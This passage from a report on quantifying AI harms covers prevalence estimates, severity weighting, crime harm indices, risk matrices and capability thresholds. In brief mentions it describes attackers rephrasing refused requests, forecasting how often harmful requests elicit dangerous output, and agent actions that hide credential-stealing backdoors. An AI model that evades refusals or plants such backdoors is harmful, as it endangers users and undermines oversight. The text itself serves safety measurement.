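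The suicide figure for messages uses a wider definition than the one for users, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the number of such messages per person. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because a user can show signs of more than one problem. The weekly figures aren't enough to work out yearly totals either. If the same 1.35 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.35 million, but it would be many times higher if most were new each week.

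OpenAI calls these numbers initial estimates that "may change materially", and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when events are so rare. It also says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful fraction of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

OpenAI's post also estimates that one in 10,000 messages (0.01%) shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier with a specificity of 99.99% would flag that many messages even if none showed real signs. The post gives neither error rates nor intervals, and doesn't say whether OpenAI corrected for false alarms, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.01% is real. The figures are good evidence that such conversations are a small share of use but probably numerous. They are too uncertain to show that suicidal planning and emotional reliance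 are equally common.

They also count signs of distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders found that 91% of the new model's answers complied with the company's policy. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the other 9% by 1.35 million people therefore wouldn't show how many of them get a bad answer each week.

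OpenAI doesn't seem to have published new rates since then. In its February 2026 update, it announced new ways to simulate long conversations about mental health but gave no new prevalence figures. In a later post, it mentioned only "much rarer cases" among hundreds of millions of safe interactions. NPR was still using the 0.15% figure in August 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. That result is encouraging about the quality of the answers, but it doesn't measure how many people need them.

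### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Before releasing a model, a developer has no traffic to sample. The developer might try 1,000 dangerous requests, see 1,000 refusals, and conclude from the rule of three that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time. But if users make a million such requests, a failure rate below 0.3% could still mean nearly 3,000 failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same test by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request it refuses today may work on the hundredth attempt. The elicitation probability is tiny for most requests, and much of the risk comes from the few where it is highest.

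They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the far tail takes one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, after converting each elicitation probability p into a score

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the score that only one request in n exceeds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

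Suppose that in a test, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If ψ follows a straight line, every further tenfold increase in n also multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

| One request in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
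|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | test |
| 1,000 | 1% | test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | forecast |

No request in the test worked more than about once in 100 attempts, but the developer would expect the most effective of a million requests to work about a quarter of the time.

The method can also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all requests, which may be high even if no single request reliably produces one. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

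Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared them with results for up to 90,000 other requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were that close. The average error for these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The large misses were mostly for tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

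A lognormal model did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its estimates were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they make an AI model look safer than it is.

The forecasts depend on the assumption that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests. This could be roughly true of ordinary users if the developer builds the test from past traffic. It is much less plausible for attackers, who can rephrase a request after each refusal until something works. Jones and colleagues didn't test the method against such attackers. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to 100 million would cover five. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword,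 because sampling full answers took a lot of computation. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the method was right 75% of the time about when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

These forecasts help the analyst estimate *a*, the term in the expected-harm formula for the chance that the assistant gives a damaging response. The analyst still needs usage data to estimate how many people make the request, and other evidence to estimate how much the response adds to the danger.

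### Harms that nobody has defined

All of these methods require naming a harm first. A classifier needs a definition, reviewers need to know what to look for, and Jones and colleagues need a behaviour they can recognize in an answer. If a search of a million conversations finds no sign of suicidal planning, it is still possible that another harm is common in them.

OpenAI's process begins with mapping the types of potential harm, and its list has grown. In October 2025, its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and it said it would add tests for emotional reliance and for other mental health emergencies. Even a perfect suicide classifier could have missed a user who neglected friends and family for ChatGPT but never mentioned suicide.

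Reviewers can also note anything that worries them outside the definition, which takes little extra effort because they are already reading the conversations. But they will notice only problems visible in a single transcript, so they may miss a harm that builds up over months of ordinary conversations.

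## Putting numbers on severity

An analyst who has estimated how often a harm occurs still needs its mean severity, s. AI companies already have models that score conversations and actions for concern or risk, but they designed those scores for other purposes, and using the average score as s can reverse a ranking of harms.

### Concern scores and risk scores

For Clio's concern score, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to show concerning behaviour. The score measures likelihood rather than the size of a harm, so an obvious request for banned sexual content and a request for a nerve agent could both get a 5.

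The researchers compared the score with the flags of Anthropic's safety classifiers, treating the score as the truth because they had found it highly reliable. The correlation between a cluster's mean score and its flag rate was 0.71, and the clusters where the two disagreed pointed to mistakes by the classifiers. They had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and advice on job applications, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Averages work well for finding such mistakes, because a classifier that misses most of a cluster will have a visibly low flag rate there.

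Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a longer scale, from 1 to 10. It covers agents, which are models with tools that let them act, such as by running code or sending messages. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions of this kind) from its public programming interface and had Claude rate each one for risk. A 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and plotted each cluster by its mean risk and mean autonomy.

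Most clusters had low risk scores. Hiding backdoors that steal access keys had a mean risk of 6.0, and moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory had 4.8, though Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest clusters were tests. Responding to fire emergencies and deploying bug fixes to live websites both had a mean of 3.6. A mistake in a fire can kill someone, while a company can usually reverse a faulty bug fix, so it is hard to say how much harm a 3.6 represents. Anthropic gave Claude no rigid criteria for each level and treats the scores as "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements".

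Claude also judged 0.8% of the actions in the sample irreversible, or about 8,000. Reversibility is only part of severity. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and most such emails do no harm.

Software engineering made up nearly 50% of tool calls, partly because a single coding task involves many calls. As in Clio's published lists, Anthropic left out clusters with too few tool calls or customers. Anthropic concludes that the averages are reassuring but "can obscure deployments at the frontier".

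### Why averaging the ratings fails

Suppose the levels of a five-point rating stand for harms of 0, 1, 10, 1,000 and 100,000. The table shows two clusters of 100 conversations each.

| Cluster | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean rating | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1,000 |
| B | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.04 | 100,000 |

Cluster B has the lower mean rating but 100 times the harm. The mean gives every step on the scale equal weight, but here the step from 1 to 2 adds 1 unit of harm and the step from 4 to 5 adds 99,000.

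To keep their published chart readable, Tamkin and colleagues left out clusters with a mean concern score below 1.75. That cutoff would exclude Cluster B. It would also exclude a cluster in which 18% of conversations scored 5 and the rest scored 1, since its mean is 1.72.

When each level means ten times as much harm as the one below, the rating is a logarithm of harm. Averaging the ratings then corresponds to taking the geometric mean of harm, which a few large values barely affect. If level 1 stands for a harm of 1 and level 5 for 10,000, the geometric mean for cluster B is 10^0.04, or about 1.1, while the ordinary mean is (99 × 1 + 10,000)/100, or about 101. Expected harm requires the ordinary mean, because only that mean gives total harm when multiplied by the number of conversations.

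An analyst can avoid the error by converting each rating to a severity weight before averaging. It is better still to report the number of conversations at each level, as Sharma and colleagues did with the frequencies of their mild, moderate and severe cases, so that readers who dislike the weights can use their own. Readers can see from the counts in the table, but not from the means of 3.0 and 1.04, that B is worse than A if one level 5 case matters more than 100 level 3 cases.

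False alarms at the top level inflate the harm estimate especially, because each one has such a large weight. In a cluster of a million harmless conversations, wrongly rating just 100 as level 5 would add 10 million units of harm. Reviewers should read the conversations rated at the top level before anyone applies the weights. If the harm is heavy-tailed, they should also estimate each case's severity separately, since "substantial harm" could mean one stolen payroll or an epidemic.

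### Prison days as a measure of harm

Criminologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because police statistics traditionally count a murder and a stolen chocolate bar as one crime each. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, by Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, weights each offence by the days in prison that sentencing guidelines recommend. It uses the lowest starting point for someone with no previous convictions, before a judge considers anything that makes the case more or less serious. If the starting point is a fine, it uses the time it would take to earn the money at the minimum wage.

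Their figures for 2011/12 cover 17 types of crime. The table shows five of them, with ranks calculated from those figures.

| Offence | Recorded crimes | Weight in days | Total days | Rank by count | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal damage other than arson | 598,798 | 2 | 1.2 million | 1 | 12 |
| Shop theft | 308,326 | 2 | 0.6 million | 3 | 15 |
| Robbery | 74,688 | 365 | 27.3 million | 12 | 2 |
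| Rape | 16,038 | 1,825 | 29.3 million | 16 | 1 |
| Homicide | 553 | 5,475 | 3.0 million | 17 | 9 |

Rape made up 0.5% of the crimes and about 24% of the harm. Homicide has the highest weight but ranks only ninth because it is rare.

Sherman and colleagues also criticize an American scale as quite truncated. It gives 14 points to a murder and 1 to a minor misdemeanour, so 15 minor misdemeanours outweigh a murder. A safety team that used 1 to 10 ratings as weights would have the same problem.

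They propose leaving out crimes that police or store detectives discover themselves, such as drug possession, because those counts rise with enforcement. A safety team should be equally careful with abuse that its investigators find, since hiring more investigators would make the product look more dangerous.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses the sentences that courts actually pass. ONS (2016) calculates the weight of an offence in its Crime Severity Score as

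$$w = r_c\,\ell_c + r_o\,\ell_o + r_f\,\ell_f$$

where each r is the fraction of offenders who receive a prison sentence, a community order or a fine, and each ℓ is the average length of that punishment in days of prison or their equivalent. For shoplifting this is 0.19 × 56 + 0.24 × 8 + 0.17 × 0.96, or about 13. Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, lists a weight of 7,979 for the category of murder, manslaughter and infanticide. One such killing therefore counts as much as about 610 shop thefts. In the Cambridge index, a homicide counts as much as about 2,700.

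The severity score can move in the opposite direction from the crime count. Between the years ending March 2003 and March 2016, recorded crime per person fell by 17% in Suffolk while the score rose by 12%. ONS notes that better recording of crime was probably an important reason for the rise, so the county may not have become more dangerous.

The main criticism of the score is that sentences depend on the offender as well as the crime. Judges give longer sentences to people with previous convictions and shorter ones to people who plead guilty. Lewis et al. (2024) point to evidence that courts in England and Wales punish ethnic minority offenders more harshly, particularly for drug crimes. This could inflate the weight of drug crimes and send more police to areas where many ethnic minority people live. The police would make more arrests there, and the resulting sentences would enter the next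 set of weights. The weight for drug trafficking rose from 513 to 667 when the ONS updated its data, which fits this argument, but sentences can lengthen for other reasons.

A safety team could create a similar loop if it weighted each kind of misuse by how often it bans the accounts involved. If the team was stricter about one kind from the start, that kind would get a high weight, which would lead to more investigators and then more bans.

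The Cambridge index largely avoids this problem, but it has other gaps. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Crime Harm Index?* notes that in May 2023 there was no sentencing guideline for the new offence of non-fatal strangulation. Lewis et al. add that the index misses the cumulative harm of repeated abuse, which can exceed the sum of the separate offences. Similarly, if a chatbot reinforces someone's delusion a little more each day, scoring each conversation separately would probably understate the harm.

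Ashby applied both indices to the same crimes from 2015–16. Rape accounted for 36.3% of all harm in the Cambridge index and 20.1% in the ONS score, while domestic burglary accounted for 2.1% and 16.1%. The West Midlands police area had the third highest rate of harm by one method and the seventeenth highest by the other. If a quarter of central government funding had been distributed according to each force's share of harm, the choice of index would have changed the annual grant by more than £1 million for 33 of the 43 forces.

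Still, rape and violence with injury were the two largest categories in both indices, though in opposite order. Ashby considers both indices imperfect but better than unweighted counts. For an AI team, the comparison suggests that reasonable sets of weights may put the same few harms at the top but rank the middle of the list very differently.

### Disability-adjusted life years

Health researchers use a unit called the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which stands for one lost year of healthy life. The total for a disease is

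$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost to early death} + \sum_i w_i\,t_i$$

where t is the time that person i spends ill and w is a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). In the 2013 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, the worldwide project that made the unit popular, the weight is 0.145 for a mild episode of depression and 0.658 for a severe one. Six months of severe depression therefore costs 0.33 DALYs. A death 45 years early costs 45, as much as about 137 of those episodes.

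The weights come from surveys. For the 2010 edition, researchers described pairs of people with different health problems to about 30,000 respondents and asked which person was healthier. Some respondents also compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness, which let the researchers convert the answers into weights on the scale from 0 to 1.

Counting this way moved mental illness far up the list of health problems. In the study's estimates for 1990, psychiatric conditions caused just over 1% of deaths worldwide but almost 11% of the total burden, and depression ranked fourth among all causes.

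Critics object that the method values a year with a disability below a healthy year, so extending a disabled person's life can seem to achieve less than extending a healthy person's. Defenders reply that the weights measure the loss of health, not the worth of a person's life. The weights also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. For example, the weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 in the study's early editions to about 0.2 in the 2010 edition.

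### Setting weights for AI harms

No court or health survey has produced a full set of weights for harms from AI assistants, so a safety team has to make its own. It should begin by listing outcomes for each cluster, because one topic can lead to several. Bad advice about a medicine dose might cause a day of worry, a stay in hospital or a death. Suppose these make up 95%, 4.9% and 0.1% of harmful cases, and cost 0.1, 3 and 16,425 days of healthy life. The mean severity is then

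$$0.95\times0.1+0.049\times3+0.001\times16{,}425\approx 16.7$$

Death contributes 16.4 of the 16.7 days, although it occurs in only one in a thousand harmful cases. A team that considered only the typical harmful case would underestimate the average harm by a factor of more than 100.

Next, the team needs a unit and some anchors, which are outcomes with agreed weights that raters can compare other outcomes against. Without anchors, one rater's 100 could mean the same as another's 10,000. A day of healthy life is a convenient unit because disability weights already exist for many injuries and illnesses. In the example above, the anchor for death is 45 lost years, or 16,425 days.

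Raters then estimate how many people an outcome affects, how deeply it affects each of them on a scale from 0 to 1, and how long the effect lasts. Multiplying the three gives the severity. The duration accounts for reversibility, since people recover quickly from harm that is easy to undo. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome | People | Depth | Days until recovery | Severity in days |
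|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stay in hospital after a wrong dose | 1 | 0.2–0.5 | 2–10 | 0.4–5 |
| Delusion that a chatbot confirmed | 1 | 0.1–0.5 | 180–1,800 | 18–900 |
| Leak of 1,000 people's home addresses | 1,000 | 0.001–0.02 | 30–300 | 30–6,000 |
| Death 45 years early | 1 | 1 | never, so 16,425 | 16,425 |

The ranges in the last column are wider than they need to be because they come from multiplying the lowest estimates together and the highest together. If three estimates could each be wrong by a factor of 3, this method gives a possible error of a factor of 27 in either direction. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Their squares add on a logarithmic scale, so the typical error of the product is a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. The wider range is safer if the same bias, such as a rater's strong feelings about privacy, could affect all three estimates.

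The assistant's added contribution also needs a rating. But d, the rise in the chance of harm, already accounts for harm that would have happened anyway, so lowering the severity for the same reason would discount that harm twice.

An assistant can also make a harm worse without making it much more likely. In that case, the added harm is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{help})\times s_{\text{help}} - P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no help})\times s_{\text{no help}}$$

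For example, a fraudster working alone might succeed 5% of the time and cause a harm of 10 with each success. With the assistant's help, the fraudster might succeed 6% of the time and cause a harm of 15. The assistant raises the expected harm from 0.5 to 0.9, an increase of 0.4. Multiplying the one-percentage-point rise in the chance of success by the severity of 15 gives only 0.15, because it leaves out the extra harm from frauds that would have succeeded anyway.

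Several people should rate each outcome separately before they discuss it, including some who have worked with the harm directly, such as doctors or fraud investigators. Their estimates may differ by orders of magnitude. If three raters say 10, 100 and 10,000, the geometric mean is 215 and the ordinary mean is 3,370. The geometric mean is reasonable if the raters are making noisy guesses at the same number. The ordinary mean is right if each rater has a one in three chance of being correct, because the expected severity then includes the chance that it is 10,000. The team often can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth, so it should keep all three estimates and calculate expected harm using both the lowest and the highest.

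Sherman and colleagues want any weighting of crimes to come from a democratic process, give consistent results and cost almost nothing to use. Weights that a company's staff choose in private fail the first test, even if they pass the other two. Publishing the weights would partly make up for this. ONS publishes its full list so that analysts can reproduce the results.

### Severity depends on who is asking

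Setting a severity weight for "bad financial advice" means assuming some typical person who follows it. Someone with savings may lose a little money, while someone deep in debt may lose their home.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They wrote questions about health and money based on Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another model, o3, then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then with a particular user's profile.

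The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") for the generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. The drop occurred with all three models and for both health and money. For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

Because people mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they added up to five facts about the user to each question. The gap still did not close completely, whether they added the facts users said they were most likely to mention or the ones professionals considered most relevant to safety.

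Kempermann and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not formally validate the judge model against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Their score also combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and its levels have no fixed ratio, so we can't use a drop from 5 to 3 to calculate how much larger s should be.

A team can allow for vulnerability by setting separate severity weights for different kinds of user. Suppose a wrong answer about debt has a severity of 1,000 for the most vulnerable 5% of the people who ask and 10 for everyone else. The mean severity is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 10, or 59.5, about six times the severity for a typical user. The share of users who are most vulnerable is hard to estimate, because people rarely describe their finances and health in full. It will also differ between clusters, since people who ask how to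 stop a repossession are probably more vulnerable than people who ask about index funds.

### Can death, lost privacy and eroded judgement share a scale?

One argument for a single scale is that a team can't avoid comparing these harms. If it has the staff to study only twenty clusters out of thousands, choosing a privacy cluster over a medical one already implies that the privacy cluster matters more. Ashby makes the same point about police forces, which have to compare crimes because giving more attention to some means giving less to others. Writing the weights down at least lets other people see the comparison and argue with it. Sentencing guidelines show that a society can put theft, fraud, rape and murder on one scale and use it every day.

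But Ashby also explains that the comparison is difficult because crimes can cause financial, emotional, social and environmental harm, and one crime may be worse than another financially but less harmful socially. Sentencing guidelines get much of their authority from the public process behind them, and AI harms have no equivalent.

A single scale also implies that enough small harms outweigh a death. With the weights above, 16,425 people who each lose one healthy day count as much as one person who dies 45 years early. Many people think that no number of lost days could be as bad as a death. Others reply that societies often accept such trades, for instance when they set speed limits that save everyone a few minutes and cause some deaths. That reply is fairly convincing for small risks spread over millions of users, but less so when a conversation shows that a particular person is in danger.

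A scale based on health may miss harms to privacy and judgement almost entirely. If a company leaks someone's medical records and nobody misuses them, the person may lose no healthy days, but most people would still say the company wronged that person. Someone who lets a chatbot make their decisions may be happy about it, so asking them wouldn't reveal the harm either. The weight for eroded judgement therefore depends on how much independent thinking matters in a good life, which neither usage data nor health surveys can measure.

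A sensible compromise is to keep a separate total for each kind of harm and convert between them only when a decision requires it. The team can then calculate the conversion rate at which two clusters would change order. Suppose one cluster leads to 2 deaths a year, and another leads 5,000 people to give up making their own decisions for a year. The first cluster is worse if one death counts for more than 2,500 of those cases. If every rater puts the figure well above 2,500, the team can rank the clusters without agreeing on an exact weight. If one rater says 500 and another says 10,000, the team should report both orders and explain that they result from this disagreement.

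## Turning frequency and severity into an order of priority

A team that has estimated each harm's frequency and severity needs a rule for combining the two. The table applies six such rules to the five invented clusters from the expected-harm example.

| Rule | Order of priority |
|---|---|
| Share of conversations | homework, relationships, spam, crisis, weapon |
| Expected harm, single values | crisis, weapon, relationships, spam, homework |
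| Expected harm, averaged over ranges | weapon, crisis, relationships, spam, homework |
| Risk matrix | crisis, relationships, then homework, spam and weapon tied |
| Expected shortfall | weapon, crisis, relationships, spam, homework |
| Separate lists | weapon on its own list; on the other, crisis, relationships, spam, homework |

All the rules except share rank the four clusters of ordinary conversations in much the same order. The weapon request ranks anywhere from first to tied for last, depending on the rule.

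### Expected harm with ranges

Ranking by expected harm uses everything the team has estimated, and splitting a cluster doesn't change the total. But a single number doesn't show how much of the estimate is guesswork. The team can test how much the order depends on the guesses by drawing values at random from each cluster's range and ranking again.

A spreadsheet can do this. The analyst multiplies each estimate of H by f^Z, where Z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and f is the typical error. If f is 3, about two thirds of the draws are within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The analyst makes one draw for every cluster, notes which cluster ranks first, and repeats this thousands of times. The invented errors below would give roughly these results.

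| Cluster | Estimate of H | Typical error (f) | Comes first | Mean of all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 8,000 | 2 | under 0.5% | 10,000 |
| Relationships | 15,000 | 3 | 2% | 27,000 |
| Spam | 10,000 | 2 | under 0.5% | 13,000 |
| Crisis | 250,000 | 3 | 62% | 460,000 |
| Weapon | 100,000 | 10 | 36% | 1.4 million |

Crisis ranks first most often, but the weapon's mean is three times as high. Three quarters of that mean comes from the highest 5% of the weapon's draws, those above about 4.4 million.

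Strictly, expected harm is a mean, so the last column should decide the order. A draw in which the weapon does 10 million units of harm matters more than one in which crisis is slightly ahead. But the weapon's mean depends heavily on f, which is a guess. If f is 5 instead of 10, the mean falls to about 365,000 and crisis ranks first, while the weapon's chance of coming first falls only from 36% to 32%. An analyst should therefore report both columns, because a cluster that leads in only one of them does so because of the assumed width of a range.

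Some errors affect several clusters at once. If the analyst measures both crisis and weapon harm in deaths, an error in the weight given to a death changes both estimates by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The analyst should draw that weight once per round and use it in both rows, because drawing it separately for each would make the order look less certain than it is.

### Risk matrices

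Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. A team can fill in a matrix in an afternoon without agreeing on exact numbers. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu note that a matrix can promote discussion and help distinguish high risks from low ones.

The ratings can also put risks in the wrong order, as the risk analyst Cox showed in 2008. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, which uses an American military standard to compare two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small spills have negligible severity, so their overall rating is medium, while the weekly spill rates as high.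 But five ounces an hour is 52.5 pounds a week, so the leak with the lower rating loses more than five times as much fuel.

Moving the borders between the bands can't fully solve this. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, risk is likelihood times severity, and two neighbouring cells both cover severities from 0.6 to 0.8. The cell for likelihoods from 0.2 to 0.4 has a lower rating than the cell for likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.39 and a severity of 0.79 has a risk of 0.31 but gets the lower rating, while one with a likelihood of 0.41 and a severity of 0.61 has a risk of 0.25 and gets the higher rating. This can happen at any border where the rating changes, because severity varies within the band. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through Cox's proof, calls the result seriously counter-intuitive.

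Errors near a border may be tolerable if most hazards are far from one. The more serious problem arises when likelihood falls as severity rises. Suppose a matrix divides each scale into a low and a high band at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both its likelihood and its severity are in the low band, and medium if only one of them is. Suppose also that the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75.

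- If both are below 0.5, both must also be above 0.25, so the risk is between 0.125 and 0.14.
- If one is above 0.5, the other must be below 0.25, so the risk is below 0.125.

Every hazard rated low is then worse than every hazard rated medium. Tossing a coin would put half of those pairs in the right order, while the matrix gets all of them wrong. Eight to Late calls the matrix "worse than useless" in such cases. This matters for AI harms because common requests are probably less harmful on average than rare ones.

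A five-by-five matrix fails in another way when applied to the invented clusters. Its likelihood bands, in harmful cases per million conversations, are under 1, 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and above 1,000. Its severity bands are under 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and above 10,000. Each cluster's score is the product of its two band numbers, a method many teams use.

| Cluster | Harmful cases per million | Severity | Bands | Score |
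|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 8,000 | 1 | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Relationships | 300 | 50 | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Spam | 5,000 | 2 | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Crisis | 5 | 50,000 | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| Weapon | 0.00001 | 10 billion | 1 × 5 | 5 |

The weapon and homework get the same score, even though the weapon's expected harm is 12.5 times as high. The top severity band has no upper limit, so severities of 50,000 and 10 billion both fall in it. The team could fix this by adding more tenfold bands and summing the band numbers instead of multiplying them. The score would then be a rough logarithm of expected harm, but a team with enough information to do that might as well calculate H directly.

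### Expected shortfall

Expected harm treats a certain loss of 100,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10 billion as equally bad. People who would rather pay to avoid the second can rank harms by expected shortfall, the mean loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. If Q(u) is the loss that stays unexceeded in a fraction u of outcomes, the expected shortfall for the worst fraction f is

$$ES_f=\frac{1}{f}\int_{1-f}^{1}Q(u)\,du$$

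Banks and insurers use this measure because they can learn little from an average year about whether they would survive a terrible one. In the AI example, if the same million conversations were run 100,000 times, the weapon request would on average lead to a catastrophe in one run and do no harm in the rest. The worst 1% is 1,000 runs, so their mean harm is 10 billion divided by 1,000, or 10 million.

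| Cluster | Mean harm | Mean harm in the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 8,000 | 8,200 |
| Relationships | 15,000 | 17,000 |
| Spam | 10,000 | 10,300 |
| Crisis | 250,000 | 590,000 |
| Weapon | 100,000 | 10 million |

The three common harms barely change, because random variation averages out over hundreds or thousands of independent cases. For example, each of the 10,000 spam conversations has a 50% chance of causing harm with a severity of 2. The number of harmful cases has a standard deviation of 50, so total harm has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The worst 1% of runs average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 10,300. This assumes the cases are independent. A faulty update that made the assistant's relationship advice worse for everyone would give that cluster a much longer tail.

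Expected shortfall is better here than value at risk, a related measure equal to the loss at the edge of the worst 1% of runs. For the weapon, that loss is zero because far fewer than 1% of runs end in catastrophe.

The choice of f is arbitrary, however, and it affects both the size of the gap and the order. With the worst 5% of runs, the weapon ranks ahead of crisis by a factor of 4 instead of 17, and crisis ranks first if f is above about a quarter. The measure also depends on how finely the software divides the traffic. If k-means splits the crisis cluster into two independent halves, their expected shortfalls at 1% add up to about 760,000, compared with 590,000 for the whole cluster.

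Data are also scarce in the tail. A team with records of 1,000 harmful cases has only ten in the worst 1%. For a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less, the expected shortfall is infinite, like the mean. For the weapon, the calculation adds no information, because it only divides the product of the same two guesses, the 1 in 100,000 and the 10 billion, by 0.01.

### Separate lists and capability thresholds

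A team can also take catastrophic harms out of the ranking and decide how to handle them based on what a model is able to do, however rarely anyone asks for it. AI developers use this approach for the worst risks.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

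- A plausible causal path leads from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability with tests.
- The harm would be severe by the definition above.
- The outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

None of these is about how often users make such requests. OpenAI explains in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

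The three tracked areas are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This comparison resembles the subtraction in d, the rise in the chance of harm, because both leave out what people could have done anyway. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development and commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

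When OpenAI judges its safeguards, it does consider how likely severe harm is in an actual deployment, given those safeguards and the ways people might get around them. An internal advisory group makes this judgement, and the company's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable ones. The formula for expected harm partly supports this, because d falls when people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release with weaker safeguards could justify another. OpenAI's conditions include that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's.

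OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document sets a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over a model. It then assigns capabilities to tiers and considers the scale and probability of the remaining risk before deciding whether to accept it.

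The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, leads to a similar sequence. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, though it warns that the framework may not follow the code in every respect. Developers using the framework identify risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. In a later version, developers compare the results with risk tiers and evaluate their safeguards against the measured risk. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in the updated version of Anthropic's own policy of this kind.

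The weapon row shows the advantage of a threshold. The team has to find out whether the model can give serious help, which tests can at least partly answer. It can do this without deciding whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, or whether the harm would be 1 billion or 10 billion.

#### What the thresholds miss

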